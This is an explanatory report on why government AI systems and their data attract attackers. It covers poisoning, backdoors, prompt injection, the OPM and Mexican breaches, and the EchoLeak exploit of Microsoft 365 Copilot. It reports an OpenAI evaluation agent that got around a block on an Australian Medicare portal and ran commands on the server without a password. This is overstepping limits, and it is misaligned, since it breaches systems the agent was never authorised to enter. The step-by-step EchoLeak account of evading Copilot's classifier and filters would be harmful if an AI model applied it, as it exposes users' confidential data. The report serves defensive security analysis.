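# Why government AI systems and their training data are attractive targets for adversarial attack

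## What an attack on an AI system is, and what makes a target worth attacking

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave, reveal information or stop working. An attacker can break into the servers and networks it runs on, as with any other computer system. But a model also learns its behaviour from data, so someone who controls a little of that data, or a little of what the model reads later, may be able to change what it does without breaking into anything. Governments now run many AI systems, often on records that cover whole populations, and some security writers argue that this makes these systems unusually attractive to attackers.

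An imaginary benefits agency, used here as an example, licenses a generative model (a model that produces text, images or code from patterns learned in training) from a technology company and runs it as an assistant. Claimants type questions and upload payslips and medical letters. Caseworkers ask the assistant to summarise a claim and propose a decision, and a second, smaller model scores each payslip for signs of forgery. Real agencies are close to this. The US Social Security Administration reported 17 AI uses in 2025 that support service delivery and benefits processing, 52% of its total, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Brookings.

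### The parts an attacker can reach

The supplier's model was trained on a vast body of mostly public text. The agency then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case several years of past claims and decision letters. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. When a claimant asks a question, the system also performs retrieval, which means it finds relevant passages in the rulebook and the claimant's own file and adds them to the model's input for that answer, without training the model on them. Anyone who can make a claim can supply user input. All these points, along with the supplier's staff, servers and subcontractors, form the attack surface.

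An attacker who controls one part of an AI system also gains some control over other parts, though usually less. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) describe this pattern in *Threat Modeling for AI*, drawing on their security work at the chip maker Intel. An attacker who can change the training data at will can influence the resulting model but cannot dictate its weights. An attacker who can slip one document into the retrieved passages can influence the answer, because those passages are part of the model's input.

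*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes a system whose operators periodically fine-tune it on data from daily use. If the benefits agency does that, this year's conversations with claimants become next year's training data, and an attacker could influence the model's training through the public question box, a route that is easy to overlook.

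Agencies have the least visibility into the parts of an AI system that come from suppliers. Building a model from scratch costs so much that developers often use datasets or trained models from others. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that the people who must defend the finished product often have little or no visibility into the systems that produced those components. Government agencies normally use outside suppliers. Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed US federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed who did the development.

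### Secrecy, tampering and outages

Security specialists sort the possible harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden tampering with AI models, applies these terms to AI. Confidentiality means that the weights, the training data, user inputs and the model's answers stay secret. Integrity means that nobody has secretly altered the weights, the training data or the machines that run them. Availability means that the service works when needed. At the benefits agency, a leak of medical letters breaches confidentiality, an assistant that wrongly tells eligible people they do not qualify may signal a breach of integrity, and an outage on payment day is a failure of availability.

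Banerjee and Aarne think integrity, or protection from tampering, gets too little attention. Suppliers already have a commercial reason to prevent outages, which cost them revenue, and theft of model weights has prompted some serious defensive work. (The commercial incentive is weaker for an agency, whose claimants cannot take their claims to a competitor.) Tampering is also harder to find in a model than in ordinary software. A reviewer can locate the faulty line in a conventional program, but a model's behaviour emerges from training on enormous datasets, and a few bad examples leave no such line.

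### Kinds of attack

Kiribuchi and colleagues count eleven kinds of attack and classify them by technique. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies them by type of system and by the attacker's aim, so the same technique can appear under several headings. Prompt injection, for example, corresponds to six NIST entries. Seven kinds matter for government systems.

In data poisoning, an attacker places false or malicious examples in training data to change how the model behaves. A fraud ring that expects the agency to train its forgery checker on past claims might file many sham claims with payslips from one fictitious employer, hoping the checker will learn to treat those payslips as normal.

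A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an AI assistant might recommend approval whenever a letter contains a particular odd phrase. Testers who never enter that phrase will see the model behave normally. Poisoning the training data is a common way to plant a backdoor.

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output, without changing the model itself. For example, a forger might adjust the image of a fake payslip until the model that checks it scores it as genuine.

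Prompt injection also arrives through the input. The attacker hides instructions in content that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A medical letter could contain a line, too faint for a caseworker to notice, that directs the assistant to recommend approval or add another claimant's details to its summary.

Training-data extraction recovers text or records from a model's training set by querying the model. It depends on memorisation, which means that the model has retained specific training text and can reproduce it. An assistant fine-tuned on decision letters might repeat a real person's letter. Extraction cannot recover documents that the assistant only retrieves, because the model was not trained on them. Those documents can leak in other ways, such as through prompt injection or an access rule that lets the assistant fetch a file the user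 should not see.

Membership inference reveals much less, only whether a given record was in the training set, but sometimes that is enough. If the agency trained a model solely on disability claims, an employer who finds that a job applicant's record was in the training set learns that the applicant has made a claim.

In model extraction, an attacker collects many of a model's answers and uses them to build a copy that behaves like it. A fraudster with a passable copy of the forgery checker can practise on it without the agency seeing the failed attempts.

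An attacker who only wants to take the service down has simpler methods. Flooding it with requests may work, and so may what Kiribuchi and colleagues call an energy-latency attack, which uses inputs that make the model consume as much computing power as possible.

### The attacker's calculation

Whether anyone bothers with any of this depends on what they stand to gain. A simple way to set out the choice is:

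expected net gain = (value of the target × chance of success) − cost − (chance of capture × penalty)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraud ring expects a scheme against the benefits assistant to bring in $2 million if it works, and gives it a one-in-ten chance of working. The expected gain is $200,000. The attempt would cost $50,000. The ring also faces a one-in-five chance of capture, which it counts as a $500,000 loss, so the expected loss from capture is $100,000. That leaves an expected profit of $50,000, but a sensible ring will still leave the assistant alone if the same people could clear $150,000 from ordinary identity theft.

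Attackers compare methods of attack as well as targets. Even if an agency's records are very valuable, a thief may take them with a stolen password without attacking the model. The records may also be valuable for reasons other than money. An intelligence service may want officials' home addresses, and it fears a diplomatic dispute rather than prison.

### The case for government as a target

Marcus Comiter made an early version of the case in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center. He described five areas, including the military and law enforcement, as "attractive targets for attack" and argued that they were growing more vulnerable as they handed critical tasks to AI. He wrote before the spread of chatbots, and his two categories, attacks on inputs and poisoning, do not single out the theft of secrets through a model's answers. His argument about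 sharing has lasted better. Military datasets are expensive to build, so different branches will want to share them, and a single compromised dataset then exposes every system that depends on it. Comiter saw the same danger when many organisations rent one model, which he called a monoculture. He also expected spies to steal military models, since a thief could then work out which inputs will fool them.

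Government use of AI has grown a good deal since. In April 2026 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, published an inventory of 3,611 AI uses for 2025. The rise over 2024 was 105% according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and 69% according to Brookings. The figures differ because the first uses a 2024 count of 1,757, while the second implies a count of roughly 2,130. Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting, which the space agency NASA gave as the reason for its jump from 18 uses to 425, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA in either year, the rise from the higher baseline is nearer 50%. About half of the entries, 1,818, were in deployment or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use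 cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, whose systems a foreign intelligence service would probably most like to reach.

For other countries, the best figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of the 36 countries surveyed used AI in at least one area of government. 86% used it for internal processes, 75% for public services and 36% for policymaking. Germany and the United States did not take part.

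The argument that these systems make especially good targets now rests on three claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One reason government systems attract attackers is that they concentrate information. Two thirds of OECD countries report widespread adoption of systems that let separate databases work together, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), an EU site's summary of the OECD findings. Nearly seven in ten let people use a secure digital identity to reach most online services, according to the OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance*. Joining records makes a break-in more valuable, because a thief gets in one place what would otherwise have to be gathered from several. It may also make a break-in less likely to succeed, if an agency guards one store better than it guarded ten. This is true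 of government databases with or without AI, but an AI assistant adds a convenient way to search across them, both for its users and for anyone who can misdirect it.

Another claim is that government AI performs critical functions, where a wrong output can deprive someone of an income or a medical treatment. Government Executive reported that US agencies labelled 445 of their AI uses "high-impact", about 12% of the total, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. That share may well understate the number of critical uses, because the label applies only where AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that this test is "extremely narrow". At the imaginary agency, officials could argue that the assistant falls outside the category because a caseworker signs every decision, even though a doctored summary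 could still lead the caseworker to deny a claim.

The OECD found, however, that governments use generative AI mostly for lower-risk work such as drafting, searching and summarising. The 200 government uses of AI it collected earlier, in *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, look more consequential, since 45% supported decisions, interpretation or forecasting. But *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, also from the OECD, warns that this collection does not represent government AI in general.

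The newest of the three claims, and the one with the least evidence so far, is that models themselves come to hold official knowledge. A model trained on an agency's records or expertise could contain that knowledge in a file that a thief can copy. Generative AI is spreading in government. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that generative uses at 11 US agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, and 64% of countries in the OECD survey use generative AI for at least one purpose. These figures don't show how many models agencies have trained on their own records. The OECD describes heavy reliance on commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot and on freely downloadable models, and an off-the-shelf assistant that only retrieves official documents has not been trained on them.

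The same figures do support Comiter's worry about monocultures. Government Executive counted 102 federal uses that run on some version of Copilot. FedScoop reported that Eric Ueland, an OMB official, said more than three quarters of large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An attacker who finds a flaw in one such product can use it against many victims, which makes finding it more worth the effort.

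Weak controls would also raise an attack's chance of success. Only 14 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey require a risk assessment before deployment, and Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the US lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Safeguards may exist even where this information is missing, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

### Who would attack, and why

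Attacking a government target also carries heavier penalties, since states can prosecute and retaliate, though how much that matters depends on the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne profile those who might tamper with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

| Attacker | Motive | Means | Restraint | Likelihood of an attempt, as Banerjee and Aarne judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
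| States | Geopolitical rivalry, intelligence, sabotage | Large budgets, secret software flaws, recruited insiders, access through suppliers | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, retaliation | Highest |
| Insiders | Ideology, grievance, recruitment by a foreign service | Legitimate access, knowledge of gaps in monitoring | Prosecution, civil liability | Moderate |
| Terrorist groups | A political cause, military advantage | Small budgets, modest skills, mostly crude poisoning of public data | Military retaliation, prosecution | Moderate, with less chance of success than a state |

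They add AI agents that develop aims of their own, which raise a different problem from deliberate attack by people.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that even a state has only a limited stock of zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about, and may not want to use one on a minor target. A foreign service would use one on the benefits assistant only if the claimants' records, or the decisions about them, were worth more to it than anything else the flaw could give it access to. An insider, by contrast, can get access with almost no effort or expense and is likely to succeed, so the main deterrent is the penalty. Access also determines which attacks are possible. Anyone can post text on the public internet and hope that a developer trains on it, but the data for later fine-tuning are mostly private, and poisoning them usually requires an insider.

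Banerjee and Aarne do not count criminals among the leading suspects. They argue that tampering with a frontier model is technically demanding and pays badly compared with ransomware, data theft or stealing the weights. They consider one way criminals might profit, which is to buy certain shares and then poison a model that investment funds consult so that it favours those shares. They doubt this would work, because nobody can predict how much the model would influence trades, regulators watch for odd market activity, and the timing would be difficult.

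This seems right, but it covers only tampering with the frontier model itself. A fraudster can collect a benefit payment by getting a false payslip past the agency's checker, without touching any frontier model. Criminals can also sell stolen claimant records. They are therefore among the agency's likely attackers, even if they have little reason to sabotage the supplier's model.

The fact that a target is attractive does not show that anyone has attacked it. Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the top threat because of their motives, their resources and their record against other technologies, such as the Stuxnet operation against a nuclear programme and the Triton malware, which targeted industrial control systems. Neither was an attack on an AI model. They thought states were unlikely to sabotage a model merely to degrade its performance, given AI capabilities when they wrote, but expected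 the incentive to grow as weapons and infrastructure came to depend on AI. In the real case of tampering they describe, a pseudonymous security researcher weakened the safety limits of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code repositories. He was not attacking a government system. The official inventories count uses of AI and do not record attacks. Even a lack of reported attacks would not show that none had happened, since an agency would not know to report a well-hidden backdoor in its model.

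## Stolen government records: the US personnel files and the Mexican registries

The best evidence that attackers want government records comes from ordinary database break-ins, including two large thefts, one American and one Mexican. The American theft happened years before agencies had AI assistants, and the Mexican attacker reportedly used commercial chatbots to help break in. Nobody tried to fool or poison an agency's AI model in either case. But agencies now want AI systems to search and learn from records like these, and the two thefts give some idea of what such records are worth and to whom.

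### The US personnel files

In July 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal government's workforce, announced that someone had stolen Social Security numbers and other sensitive details of 21.5 million people from its background investigation files. The government runs these investigations on people who apply to handle secrets. According to the announcement, which the document library HSDL reproduces, 19.7 million of those affected had applied for an investigation, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses and partners.

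OPM's description of the files, as the privacy association IAPP reported it, covers most of a life: where applicants had lived, studied and worked, who their relatives and acquaintances were, and their health, criminal and financial histories. Some files also held fingerprints. OPM at first thought the thieves had the fingerprints of 1.1 million people. That September, OPM (2015) raised the figure to 5.6 million, because it and the Defense Department had found archived records that nobody had analysed. In a separate theft the attackers took 4.2 million federal personnel records. (Adding that figure to the 21.5 million would count some people twice, since a federal employee could appear in both sets.)

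A thief could use the name and Social Security number in such a file to obtain credit. A foreign intelligence service could use the file to identify officials who might take a bribe because they have heavy debts, or who might give in to threats against relatives abroad. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, reported at the time that a foreign service could use the details to recruit spies, and that the stolen data included information about relatives and friends whom applicants had given as references.

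The information also keeps its value for a long time, because people cannot replace their fingerprints or family history as they can a bank card. OPM said in 2015 that the scope for misusing the fingerprints was limited but could change as technology developed.

The government offered the victims three years of protection against identity theft, and Congress then required ten. This protection was better suited to ordinary theft than to espionage. A credit-monitoring service can warn victims when a stranger opens an account in their name, but it can't detect a foreign intelligence service reading their files and deciding whom to approach.

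The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the committee's Republican staff, is the fullest public inquiry. It concludes that OPM could have prevented the breach and had failed to act on repeated recommendations from its own inspector general. The staff traced the first intrusion to July 2012, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). The attackers first took manuals and descriptions of OPM's computer systems, which guided their later thefts. OPM learned of this in March 2014 and only then started logging the traffic in and out of the system that held the background files. In May an attacker installed malware that the improved monitoring missed, and over July and August the attackers copied the background files. They took the 4.2 million personnel records that December and the fingerprints in March 2015.

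Because OPM had kept so few logs, nobody can say what else the attackers took. A committee staffer told Nextgov that the gap in the logs lasted about 17 months. The committee's staff also found that 99% of users needed only a password to reach OPM's networks. They thought that also requiring an identity card could have significantly delayed the theft or reduced the damage. The Intercept (2016) reported that OPM spent less on cybersecurity than nearly every other federal agency, which may have contributed to these weaknesses.

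Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the committee, rejected the report because he thought it let contractors off too lightly. He pointed out that the attackers had used a contractor's login to disguise their first movements into the network, and he considered the security rules for contractors inadequate. His account is broadly compatible with the report's, since a stolen contractor password is most useful where logging in requires only a password.

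The committee's staff linked the thefts to Axiom and Deep Panda, hacker groups that security firms have tied to China, but the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said the report did not try to establish exactly who was responsible. The staff also wrote that the files' intelligence value "cannot be overstated, nor will it ever be fully known". This is a judgement about what a foreign service could do with the files, and the committee's report does not document any case of a spy being recruited or an officer being exposed.

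### The Mexican registries

There is much less evidence for the Mexican case. In late February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, announced that an unknown hacker had been breaking into Mexican government networks since December and had stolen 150 gigabytes of data. The data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records, civil registry files and government employees' login details, according to Claims Journal (2026), an insurance trade publication. Gambit said the victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

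Gambit followed this with a technical report in April. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives the newer figures: nine agencies, a campaign lasting until mid-February, 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million records of property owners. Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, so the headline figure of 195 million tax records must include companies, dead people, duplicates or some mixture of these, and it does not show how many living people lost their data.

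According to Gambit, the hacker used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to look for weaknesses in the networks and to write and run the code that exploited them. Gambit attributed about three quarters of the remote hacking activity to Claude. The hacker used an OpenAI model mainly to interpret the stolen data. A custom program passed data from 305 internal servers through the model and produced 2,597 reports, which the hacker then fed back to Claude.

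If this is right, AI made the break-in easier and also made the stolen data more useful, since someone without a team of analysts could find out what the data contained.

Gambit believes the hacker wanted government employees' identities, possibly to create fraudulent ones. It does not think a foreign government was behind the campaign. The hacker also asked Claude where else to find such identities, which Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, took as a sign that some of the break-ins were opportunistic. Nobody has shown what the hacker did with the data.

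Nearly all of this comes from one company, Gambit. It said it found the evidence in publicly accessible material, which included long conversations between the hacker and Claude, while testing new ways to watch hackers at work. Gambit published the findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a good deal to gain from the attention. Confirmation is therefore desirable, although the timing is not evidence that Gambit invented anything.

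Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed part of what Gambit claimed. Anthropic said it had investigated the claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI said it had also banned accounts, but that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. Gambit had described ChatGPT advising the hacker on how to move through the networks and how likely detection was. Neither company confirmed how much data left Mexican servers, or whose it was.

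Mexican bodies that might have confirmed it mostly denied a breach or did not comment. The electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months. The state government of Jalisco denied a breach and said only federal networks had been affected, which, if true, would support another part of Gambit's account. The tax authority did not immediately comment. It had denied a breach in December 2025, but that denial concerned a different allegation, the sale of 120,000 digital tax receipts said to come from a mobile app (Mexico Business News, *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach*, 2025).

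It seems likely, then, that someone used commercial chatbots against Mexican government systems. The scale of the theft remains one firm's estimate.

### What changes when a government joins its records

OPM's files were valuable partly because so many of them were in one place. A made-up country shows how much difference that makes.

Suppose this country keeps 100 separate stores of 1 million records each, and that each store has a 2% chance of a breach in any year. The average yearly loss is:

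100 × 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 2,000,000 records

Now the government joins the stores into one, and the chance of a breach stays at 2%:

100,000,000 × 0.02 = 2,000,000 records

Joining the stores leaves the average loss unchanged but changes the pattern of losses. If breaches of the separate stores are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. The country therefore has a breach in most years, usually of one to three stores, and loses 1 million records from each. The joined store is breached in one year out of 50, on average, but can then lose all 100 million records.

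An official who compares only the averages would see no reason to prefer either arrangement, but a thief would prefer the joined store. Suppose that stolen records sell for ten cents each, that an attempt costs $50,000, and that one attempt in 50 succeeds. An attempt on a separate store, worth $100,000 to the thief, brings in $2,000 on average and loses money. Separate stores would still suffer breaches from attackers with lower costs or other motives. An attempt on the joined store, worth $10 million, brings in $200,000 on average, which leaves $150,000 after costs, before the thief allows for the risk of capture. More people will therefore try, and they can afford to try harder, so the chance of a breach probably won't stay at 2%.

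The chance of a successful theft could also fall, because one store is easier to guard well than 100. This is the main argument for joining the records. If better staff and closer monitoring cut the chance to 0.5%, the average yearly loss would drop to 500,000 records, a quarter of what it was, and the thief's average takings would drop to $50,000, exactly the cost of an attempt. Joined records would then be safer on average and less tempting to this thief. But the worst case would still be the loss of 100 million records, and a foreign service that valued them at far more than ten cents each would still find the attempt worthwhile.

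OPM's history supports both sides of this argument. The agency kept many records together but did not protect them well, so joining records does not by itself produce good security. After the breach, it required a second form of identification from everyone and put one official in charge of its security resources. One agency can make such changes faster than 100 can. On the other hand, OPM said it had no evidence that the attackers reached the separate systems holding federal employees' health, payroll and retirement records. Keeping those systems separate may have limited the damage.

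A government can also join its records and still restrict who sees what. Chaffetz recommended "zero trust", in which a system keeps checking users after they have logged in. Speaking at the American Enterprise Institute, he described the usual federal practice, as Nextgov reported: "Once you get on the other side of the wall, they just believe you." With proper checks after login, a stolen password would open only the files its owner needed. These limits must also apply to the staff who administer the store, whose accounts an attacker would most like to have.

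Stolen records also reveal more in combination than a count of them suggests. Gambit said that the stolen Mexican vehicle records contained licence plates, names, addresses and taxpayer numbers. Someone who held both these and the tax records could use the licence plate of a car parked outside a police station to find its owner's home address and finances. The taxpayer number appears in both sets of records, which makes them easy to match. American agencies have used Social Security numbers in much the same way, and the House Oversight Committee recommended that they use them less.

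Linked files can even expose people who are missing from them. If a foreign intelligence service compares stolen personnel records with an embassy's staff list, a supposed diplomat with no personnel record might look like an intelligence officer whose own agency keeps the file elsewhere. Because of both effects, the example above probably understates how much linking records helps an attacker, since it treats 100 million linked records as only 100 times as valuable as 1 million.

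Storing government files separately gives less protection against linking than it once did. According to Gambit, the hacker who stole the Mexican records could use software and a language model to work through the contents of 305 servers after the theft, so the government did not need to have linked the records already. Separation still forced the hacker to break into each government body's network, which took more time and carried more risk of discovery.

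### Why AI projects add copies

Governments were joining databases long before generative AI, mostly so that people would not have to give the same information to several offices. AI projects add reasons to combine and keep more data. The imaginary benefits agency's forgery checker would work better with tax and company records, which show whether an employer on a payslip exists and what it normally pays, so the project team asks for them. A model that learns from examples usually improves with more of them, so the team also asks for older claims that the agency might otherwise have archived or deleted.

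AI projects also create more copies of the data. Developers rarely train a model on the database used to pay claimants, because a mistake could stop payments. Instead, they extract a copy, then clean and label it somewhere else. An assistant that uses retrieval needs a searchable index of the documents, which often contains much of their text. A contractor may want another copy for testing. Each copy has its own administrators and passwords, and a test copy may get less attention than the original even though it holds the same people's records.

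The cost of one extra copy is easy to work out. If the original and the copy each have an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that the records leak from at least one of them is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 3.96%

That is nearly double, although the agency holds no more information than before. The finished system adds more ways to reach that information, since an attacker may be able to extract documents through an assistant, and a model may retain some of its training text.

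A 2025 dispute in the United States concerned a copy of this kind. In August, Charles Borges, then chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had placed a live copy of the agency's master file of Social Security records in a cloud environment without independent security oversight. The agency replied at the time that the data was in a long-established environment, walled off from the internet, and that it knew of no compromise. Borges alleged that the records were at risk, not that they had been stolen, and his complaint did not concern an AI model. But an agency that prepared the same file for training would also have to decide who guards the copy.

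OPM had already learned that its data could be stolen from another organisation's computers. The House Oversight Committee noted that the attackers took its 4.2 million personnel records from a shared data centre run by the Interior Department.

Some AI projects could avoid much of this by querying the original database for only the answer they need, such as whether an employer exists, instead of copying the whole register. Developers can also delete a training copy once they have finished with it. Both take extra work, and it is hard to give up a copy that might be useful for the next version of a model.

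### Intrusions that nobody directed at government

In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that can browse websites and use software tools on its own, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was evaluating its models and had given this one a question about medical spending. Nobody had told it to attack anything. The agent was looking for figures on a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked its access to certain information, it found a way around the block.

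The Medicare breach is the only one of the 2026 incidents at Australian and US government sites in which an agent is known to have reached non-public material. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence then available showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

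When the Australian government announced the breach in September, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that contacts with three other sites appeared to be "entirely normal" and had involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of those sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age later reported, drawing on emails and messages tabled in parliament, that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute before turning to the Medicare portal.

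*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, by Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) for the research lab Transluce, also describes failed attempts in North America. On 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude attempt to get past its filters. The requests matched a published test question about school counsellors and race-related bullying, which suggests that the agents were only trying to answer it. More than 10,000 requests carried a label beginning with "oai", which points towards OpenAI, but the company was still investigating when the news broke. The department found no effect on its website or databases. Cable and colleagues found similar failed attempts at Library and Archives Canada but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

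The other American incidents that OpenAI acknowledged involved public data. One agent used a login left exposed online to reach Census Bureau data, and OpenAI conceded that the agent should not have done so, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. Agents also took public information from the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and shared it on an online forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. OpenAI found that the agents had not used SEC credentials or accessed accounts or non-public information there, Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. Cable and colleagues also found no case in their own data of an agent obtaining anything that was not already public.

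These findings may change. OpenAI said it had notified "dozens" of organisations and expected its review to take months (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*).

None of this shows that an attacker chose a government as a target. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company's models often use government sites because they are authoritative sources of public information. An agency that publishes good statistics on a badly secured website can therefore attract an intrusion even if it holds nothing worth stealing.

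The Medicare portal was an old system separate from the main Medicare records, which probably helped limit the damage. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, nevertheless asked for its data to move to data.gov.au, the government's central and better-protected platform for open data. Using one well-defended store seems sensible for statistics meant for publication, because anyone can download them and combining them gives thieves almost no extra reason to attack.

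Australia learned of the intrusion almost three months after it happened. The agent entered the portal in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said investigators would also look at why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

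## One email that could draw data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

In the thefts described above, the attackers broke into the computers that held the records. If an AI assistant can search those records, an attacker can instead try to make the assistant send them out. In June 2025 the security start-up Aim Security disclosed a flaw that allowed this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could send an employee a single email and receive confidential data from the employee's files without the employee clicking anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

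Aim's researchers found EchoLeak by studying Microsoft 365 Copilot, and no one is known to have used it to steal data. Governments still have reason to care, because many of their agencies use Copilot.

### How Copilot finds its material

Copilot retrieves information from an agency's files, so its model doesn't have to be trained on them. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account of the research, explains that when an employee asks a question, Copilot queries Microsoft Graph, the service that connects a customer's Microsoft data. Copilot can draw on the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, and on the organisation's internal sites.

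Suppose a caseworker at the imaginary benefits agency asks such an assistant about the policy on backdated claims. The assistant might retrieve a page of the rulebook, an email from a manager and a letter from a claimant who wants a payment backdated. The first two come from colleagues and the third from a stranger, but the model receives all three as one long piece of text.

### Why a document can work as an instruction

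Older software is vulnerable to a similar attack, called SQL injection, that can be prevented more reliably. Someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and a badly written program runs the command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data apart and by checking that each field contains only what it should. In *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out that such checks don't work reliably for prompt injection, because a language model's input is free-form text and an instruction can take almost any form.

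The wording of a sentence often doesn't show whether it is an instruction to the assistant. "Please send me the figures for March" is an instruction if the caseworker types it to the assistant, but if it appears in a letter the caseworker wants summarised, it is something the summary should mention. A developer can train a model to give more weight to the user's words, and can mark which passages came from elsewhere. But the model still produces its answer from all the text at once, so these measures make it less likely to follow a planted instruction but don't rule it out.

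*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, considers this mixing of trusted and untrusted text the basic design flaw. He compared the model to "a person that does everything he reads". The comparison is too strong, since models ignore many planted instructions, but an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it works.

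### How the data could leave

Microsoft had foreseen prompt injection and built several safeguards against it. Aim had to get past each of them.

A smaller model, called a classifier, screened incoming text for planted instructions. Aim's email never mentioned AI and read like a request to the employee who received it, so the classifier let it through. A filter would probably struggle to block all such emails, since people in offices send each other requests all day.

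Copilot then had to retrieve the email, but an outsider can't know what an employee will ask about. Aim wrote a long email that touched on many routine office subjects to make it more likely that some part would match a question. Once the email was in the model's input, its hidden instructions had the model pick out the most sensitive information in that input and add it to a web address the attacker controlled.

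Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but Aim found a way of writing links that this filter did not recognise. The employee would still have had to click a link, whereas a browser loads images automatically, and each request includes the image's full web address and any data hidden in it. Microsoft had limited the sites from which Copilot's page could load images, but one of the approved sites belonged to Teams and would fetch material from other addresses on request. The employee's browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server.

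In its email, Aim also asked the reader not to mention the message, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. At most, the employee would have noticed what looked like a broken image.

Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack, although the employee did have to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who at least occasionally asks it to summarise emails or find information, as almost anyone who has the assistant does. A single leak could expose only what was in the model's input at the time: the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched and some background details such as names. But an attacker could have collected data each time Copilot retrieved the malicious email.

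EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click from the user. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, in which a malicious email led the assistant to find sensitive information in the inbox and hide it in a link that the user had to click for the attack to work. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

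### The score, the fix and the victims

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw. Both scores are based on an attack that is easy to carry out over a network, requires no password or user action, and exposes a great deal of confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because it also accounts for a small risk of tampering and effects beyond the flawed component.

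Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. He said the whole process took five months, which he considered very long for a flaw of this kind. He thought this was partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain such an unfamiliar problem to them.

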